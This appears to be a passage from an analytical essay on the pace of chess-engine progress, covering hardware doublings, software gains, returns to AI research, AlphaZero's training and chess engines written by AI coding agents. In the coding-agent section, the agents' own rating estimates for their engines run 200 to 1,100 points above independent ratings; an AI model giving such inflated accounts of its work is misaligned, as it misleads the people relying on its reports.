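Yudkowsky's second objection is that a trend produced by human researchers may not hold once programs do the research. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted when the central bank changed its policy, because people changed their expectations. Yudkowsky thinks trends in computing are fragile in the same way. A doubling time of 18 months reflects how fast human engineers improved chips. If the engineers were programs that ran twice as fast after each doubling,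 the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, then 4.5, and infinitely many would fit into 36 months. He does not believe this literally, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, but he does expect progress to speed up when programs do the research.

If the first doubling in the baseline climb had taken 2.15 years and each later one half as long as the one before, all 18.5 doublings would have fit into 4.3 years instead of 40. The rating range and the gain per doubling would be the same. A constant gain per doubling is compatible with a very fast climb, because the speed of the climb also depends on how quickly the doublings arrive. Felten's linear record reflects both that gain and the pace at which people built computers and wrote programs.

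The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, distrusts such reasoning. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thinks new mechanisms are far too easy to invent, so forecasters should rely on trends and concepts that have already worked well where data are plentiful. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he finds that people who rely on past trends each choose a different one and get a different answer. He prefers to explain chess progress by computing power and the accumulated time engineers spend on the programs.

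### Returns to research in 2025 and 2026

Erdil and colleagues later built a similar model for Stockfish, and recent work on AI that improves itself draws on their results. They measure software by its efficiency instead of its rating. In principle this avoids the dispute over scales, because a newer program that matches an older one with half the computing matches it whether the scale is Elo points or strength. But they had to convert rating points into efficiency, and the conversion probably made their estimate of the returns too low.

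Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort in chess at 0.825, which means that efficiency eventually doubles 0.825 times for each doubling of effort. If software did all its own research on a fixed stock of computers, returns above 1 would make each doubling of efficiency come sooner than the last. With the chess estimates, each doubling would instead take about 1.06 times as long as the one before. That figure is 2^(0.476 − 0.392), from equations that Ord sets out, where 0.392 is the estimated exponent for effort and 0.476 is the one for growing difficulty. The margin of error also allows returns slightly above 1.

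Of the fields Erdil and colleagues studied, chess has the best data but not the highest returns. Their 90% ranges for returns are 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 1.3 to 6.9 for programs that solve logic problems. The figure for chess alone is below the threshold, but *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, draws on this work and uses a default above it, 1.25, for software in general.

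*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes more cautiously from the same historical estimates that software progress would not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback loops. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Ord adds that a model of efficiency describes only getting more work from the same computers, so it leaves out any gain from greater intelligence.

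## Which assumptions make the climb take ten years or sixty

The climb from 1500 to 2850 takes 58 years if each doubling of speed adds 50 points and speed doubles every 2.15 years. It takes 9 years if each doubling adds 73 points and speed doubles every six months. The same formula gives the baseline's 40 years.

| Scenario | Calculation | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gain per doubling | 1,350 / 50 = 27 doublings; 27 × 2.15 | 58 | 23 |
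| Tan's rule | 1,350 / 60 = 22.5 doublings; 22.5 × 2.15 | 48 | 28 |
| Baseline | 1,350 / 73 = 18.5 doublings; 18.5 × 2.15 | 40 | 34 |
| Tan's rule plus 10 points a year from software | 1,350 / (60 / 2.15 + 10) | 36 | 38 |
| Doubling time of the fastest machines | 18.5 × 1.3 | 24 | 56 |
| Newborn's gain, fast machines | 1,350 / 100 = 13.5 doublings; 13.5 × 1.5 | 20 | 67 |
| Houdini 3 throughout, lower starting rating | 9.0 × 2.0 | 18 | 75 |
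| Houdini 3 throughout, Hippke's starting rating | 6.8 × 2.0 | 14 | 99 |
| Speed doubles every six months | 18.5 × 0.5 | 9 | 146 |

The 50 points per doubling is the gain Deep Blue and its predecessors made against Kasparov, with no allowance for his preparation. The 1.5-year doubling time falls between those of the fastest special machines and the fastest supercomputers, and the 2.0-year doubling time comes from home computers. The six-month doubling time is hypothetical; in the fastest sustained stretch on record, from Chess 4.5 to Belle, speed doubled about every eight months. Computing for Go has grown faster than computing for chess. It has doubled about once a year since 1990, according to Thompson and colleagues, and at that pace the baseline's 18.5 doublings would take 18.5 years.

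The best programs historically gained about 40 points a year, so only the scenarios near that figure in the last column can describe what happened. At 50 points per doubling, hardware supplies 23 points a year, so software must have supplied most of the rest. The 58 years in that scenario are an estimate of how long the climb would have taken if programmers had stopped improving their programs at the start.

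The 24-year scenario is too fast because it assumes a gain of 73 points per doubling, and the fastest machines gained less. If Chess 4.5 played at about 2050, the rating that Kopec and Bratko gave a later version, the climb to Deep Blue's 2860 took 16.2 doublings and averaged 50 points per doubling, including any gains from software. At that rate, the full range takes 27 doublings, or 35 years at 1.3 years each, which is close to the historical record.

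### Counting software only once

Let h be the points that a doubling of speed adds to an unchanged program, s the points that better software adds each year, and T the doubling time in years. While speed doubles once, software adds s × T points. A line fitted to the historical record therefore has the slope

measured gain per doubling = h + s × T

Dividing this by T gives h/T + s points a year, so adding a software term to the baseline's 73 points counts s twice.

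If an unchanged program gains 40 points per doubling, which is roughly what an equal split between hardware and software implies, software supplies the other 33 of the 73 points, or about 15 points a year. Hardware adds the other 19 of the baseline's 34 points a year, and the climb still takes 40 years. Adding software's 15 points to the 34 would count them twice, giving 49 points a year and a climb of 27 years. The table's software scenario avoids this mistake because it starts from Tan's 60 points per doubling, which roughly match the gain of an unchanged Chess 4.5. The 10 points a year it adds for software are the rest of the 37.6 points a year in the record.

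Splitting the 73 points between hardware and software changes the length of the climb only if speed doubles at a pace other than once every 2.15 years, because faster hardware would not automatically bring better software sooner.

| Years per doubling | All 73 points from hardware | 40 points from hardware, 15 a year from software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 years | 14 years |
| 1.3 | 24 years | 29 years |
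| 2.15 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 4.3 | 80 years | 55 years |

The climb takes nine years, as in the first table, only if hardware accounts for all of the historical rate of improvement. If software accounts for nearly half of it, the climb takes 14 years even with hardware doubling every six months. The actual time is probably between the two columns, because faster computers also speed up work on software.

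### The input that matters most

The first formula only multiplies and divides, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their baseline values, except in the software row, which starts from Tan's 60 points.

| Input | Values | Years | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion's rating | 2785 to 2882 | 38 to 41 | 1.1 |
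| Starting level | 1500 or 800 | 40 or 60 | 1.5 |
| Software points a year | 22 to 0 | 27 to 48 | 1.8 |
| Doubling time | 1.3 to 2.5 years | 24 to 46 | 1.9 |
| Gain per doubling, programs of the time | 100 to 50 points | 29 to 58 | 2.0 |
| Doublings needed, including modern programs | 6.8 to 27 | 15 to 58 | 4.0 |

For the historical programs, the gain per doubling and the doubling time affect the length of the climb about equally. The gain per doubling matters much more once the comparison includes modern programs, because better software more than halves the number of doublings needed. The upper limit of 22 points a year for software is Grace's total of 50 minus the 28 from hardware.

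The number of doublings is more useful to a forecaster than the number of rating points. All the scenarios in the first table cover the same 1,350 points, but they need from 6.8 to 27 doublings. The number of doublings also doesn't depend on the rating scale. Under FIDE's compressed ratings, each doubling would add 62 points instead of 73, but the whole climb would shrink in the same proportion and still take 18.5 doublings. An experimenter can measure the number of doublings directly by slowing a program until it plays like a champion, slowing it further until it plays like a club player, and comparing the two speeds.

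Counting doublings also avoids an error that comes from averaging the gains. Suppose each doubling adds 100 points in the lower half of the range and 50 in the upper half. The lower 675 points take 6.75 doublings and the upper 675 take 13.5, for a total of 20.25, or about 44 years. Dividing 1,350 by the average gain of 75 gives only 18 doublings, or 39 years. This is too low because more of the doublings occur in the upper half, where each adds less.

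### A larger budget shortens the climb once

Builders who cannot wait for faster chips can buy more of them. If speed rises in proportion to spending, then

years saved = log2(increase in budget) × doubling time

A tenfold increase in the budget replaces 3.32 doublings and saves about seven years at the baseline's pace. It moves the whole rating curve seven years earlier without changing its slope. Saving another seven years takes another tenfold increase, so a project that began with $1 million needs $10 million for the first step, $100 million for the second and $1 billion for the third. These savings are upper limits, because adding processors helps a chess program less than making one processor faster.

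Doubling computing power every six months can quickly become unaffordable. If computing gets cheaper at the pace of home computers, falling prices provide 4.6 of the 18.5 doublings needed over the nine and a quarter years of that climb. The team has to get the other 13.9 by increasing its budget about 15,000-fold. A team that began with the $5,000 behind Deep Thought would finish with a $75 million machine, which a large company could afford. A team that began with a $10 million supercomputer like Cray Blitz's would need $150 billion.

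Deep Blue was such a jump, helped by special chips, and IBM did not repeat it. Go had two. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of Go systems peaked in 2008, when the team behind the program MoGo used supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol. In 2008 programmers had just adopted a new search method that made a win against professionals look possible, which gave them a reason to spend.

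If hardware had stopped getting cheaper, as Thompson and colleagues fear it may, costs would have risen in proportion to computing power, and the last machine in the baseline climb would have cost 380,000 times as much as the first.

### AlphaZero's four hours

At the opposite extreme, the hardware is already fast enough and only the software is missing, so the second formula reduces to its software term. Stockfish has gained 38 points a year on fixed hardware, and at that rate 1,350 points would still take 36 years. But software doesn't have to improve at a steady rate, as DeepMind showed in 2017 with its program AlphaZero.

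Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. AlphaZero used a neural network that took a chess position and produced two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a number v for the expected result. A search of 800 simulated lines used both outputs to choose each move. The network began with random settings, so at first AlphaZero played random moves against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce the error

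error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when v is close to the game's result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p match π, the share of the search that went to each move. The last term keeps the network's settings θ from growing too large. Since a search usually finds better moves than the network alone, training the network to copy the search improves it, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

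AlphaZero started from random moves and overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of a training run that lasted nine hours and 44 million games. Stockfish 8 was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have crossed the range from 1500 to 2850 in less than four hours.

AlphaZero's training hardware was enormous for its time. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to play the training games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. VentureBeat gives 16 instead of 64 for the version published in 2018, but the 5,000 first-generation chips did most of the computing. Daylen Yang, a computer engineer who contributes to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

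AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play matches. It trained for four hours on 5,000 chips, or 20,000 chip-hours, so four chips would have needed about 5,000 hours, or seven months, to play the same training games. Much of the speed of this climb therefore came from a jump in spending. DeepMind used 1,250 times as many chips for training as AlphaZero needed for a match, the equivalent of more than ten doublings. But seven months is still very short compared with the historical climb.

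In the first match, at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a rating lead of 100 points. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so its rating rose more steeply with speed. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer test under tournament conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. Because the other 839 were draws, this corresponds to a lead of only about 52 points. AlphaZero also beat the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is about 350 points above version 8, so it is very probably stronger than AlphaZero was.

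Learning to play chess at champion level took far more computing power than playing at that level. By Hippke's estimate of the hardware overhang, a 1994 home computer with the right program could have matched Kasparov. But nobody in 1994 could have trained a network by AlphaZero's method in a reasonable time.

### Chess engines written by coding agents

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little human help, are another way to supply missing software. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) tests how well these agents build chess engines. Between February and April 2026, Acher asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write engines in 17 programming languages, from Java and C to Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. He could report errors, install missing tools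 and ask for a higher rating, but could not suggest any chess method. A check of 374 follow-up prompts found no violations of this rule. A typical session took 2.3 hours, and each ended when the engine could play whole games and further attempts had stopped improving it.

The study produced 34 engines, and 27 of them received an independent rating. Those 27 played at two minutes a game plus one second a move against five fixed opponents: the engines Rustic and Asymptote, rated 1820 and 2150, and Stockfish at three reduced strengths. The study also used games between the agents' engines to rate those that lost or won every game against this panel. The table compares some of the ratings with the agents' own estimates.

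| Engine | Agent's estimate | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Java, strongest | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust, strongest written from scratch | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| C++ | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 |
| Python | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| C | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 |
| Assembly language | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| Ruby, weaker of two | 920 | 1346 ± 72 |
| SQL | 900–1,020 | 523 ± 297 |

Most estimates were between 200 and 1,100 points too high. The agents had played too few games, often only 10 to 30 against each opponent, and played them too fast. They also relied on Stockfish's reduced-strength settings, but the one labelled 2400 played at only about 2050 on that computer. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' tests for 11 engines, nine of the results came within 150 points of the original estimates, but the results still averaged 348 points above the independent ratings, so the errors came from the test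 method rather than chance.

Faster computers would not have been the obvious remedy for the C engines' weak play. The fastest one examined 4.2 million positions a second, or more than 12 million per move at roughly three seconds a move. Houdini 3 needed between 370,000 and 4.1 million positions per move to play at 2850, yet the independent ratings of both C engines were close to 1400. The Python engine in the table was stronger than either, although it ran about a hundred times slower than the fastest C engine.

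The strongest engines levelled off near 2100, or between 2000 and 2200 allowing for error. According to the study, there were several reasons, including that no one asked for a grandmaster-level engine and that each session was stopped when progress stalled. The inflated estimates also made some sessions end too early. In a single retry, the agent resumed work on the C engine in the table with the same model, but tested the engine against two opponents with known ratings. Its rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30. At the baseline's pace, that 383-point gain would take more than eleven years.

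AI has built other engines that are stronger than 2100. In September 2025, *Rexigon chess* (silentshark, 2025) described an engine that AI had mostly written over a summer and put its rating at about 2400. By June 2026, *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) had presented an engine that Claude wrote in about a week, rated around 3200. That estimate comes from 640 games against four engine versions with published ratings, and the results against each implied a rating between 3150 and 3260. Claude proposed most of the technical methods, while Hogarth set the goals, ran the tests and trained a neural network on a home computer, using only the engine's games against itself. A later version is about 190 points stronger.

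Hogarth's engine crossed the whole human range in a week on one ordinary computer, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 chips. In the forum discussion of the engine, Colin Jenkins described asking one AI model after another to improve the current best engine in a collection. He planned to continue until the models stopped finding improvements, which had not happened by that summer.

### What was already known

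The agents started with knowledge that took programmers decades to gather. Nearly every engine in Acher and Jézéquel's study used alpha-beta or a closely related search, along with standard ways of ordering moves and scoring positions. These ideas were already known, although the code was mostly original (27 of the 29 engines in the main group passed a check for copied code and borrowed chess libraries). A programmer in 1965 had to invent many of these methods, and often had no computer fast enough to make them useful.

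Speed still mattered when the program stayed the same, as it had for Chess 4.5. One agent translated the strongest Java engine into Rust, a fast language, and into COBOL, an old business language that runs much more slowly. The Rust version was rated 1922 and the COBOL version 1404. At 73 points per doubling, the 518-point gap corresponds to about seven doublings of speed, though the two versions may have differed in more than speed.

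AlphaZero needed no collection of human chess knowledge, but its learning method had a long history. Silver and colleagues list earlier programs that learned to evaluate positions with neural networks. In 1995 NeuroChess won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a free chess program, when both searched only two plies. KnightCap reached master level by 2000, Giraffe played about as well as an international master in 2015, and DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level in 2016. AlphaZero's training run took hours, but researchers had spent 22 years getting there from NeuroChess.
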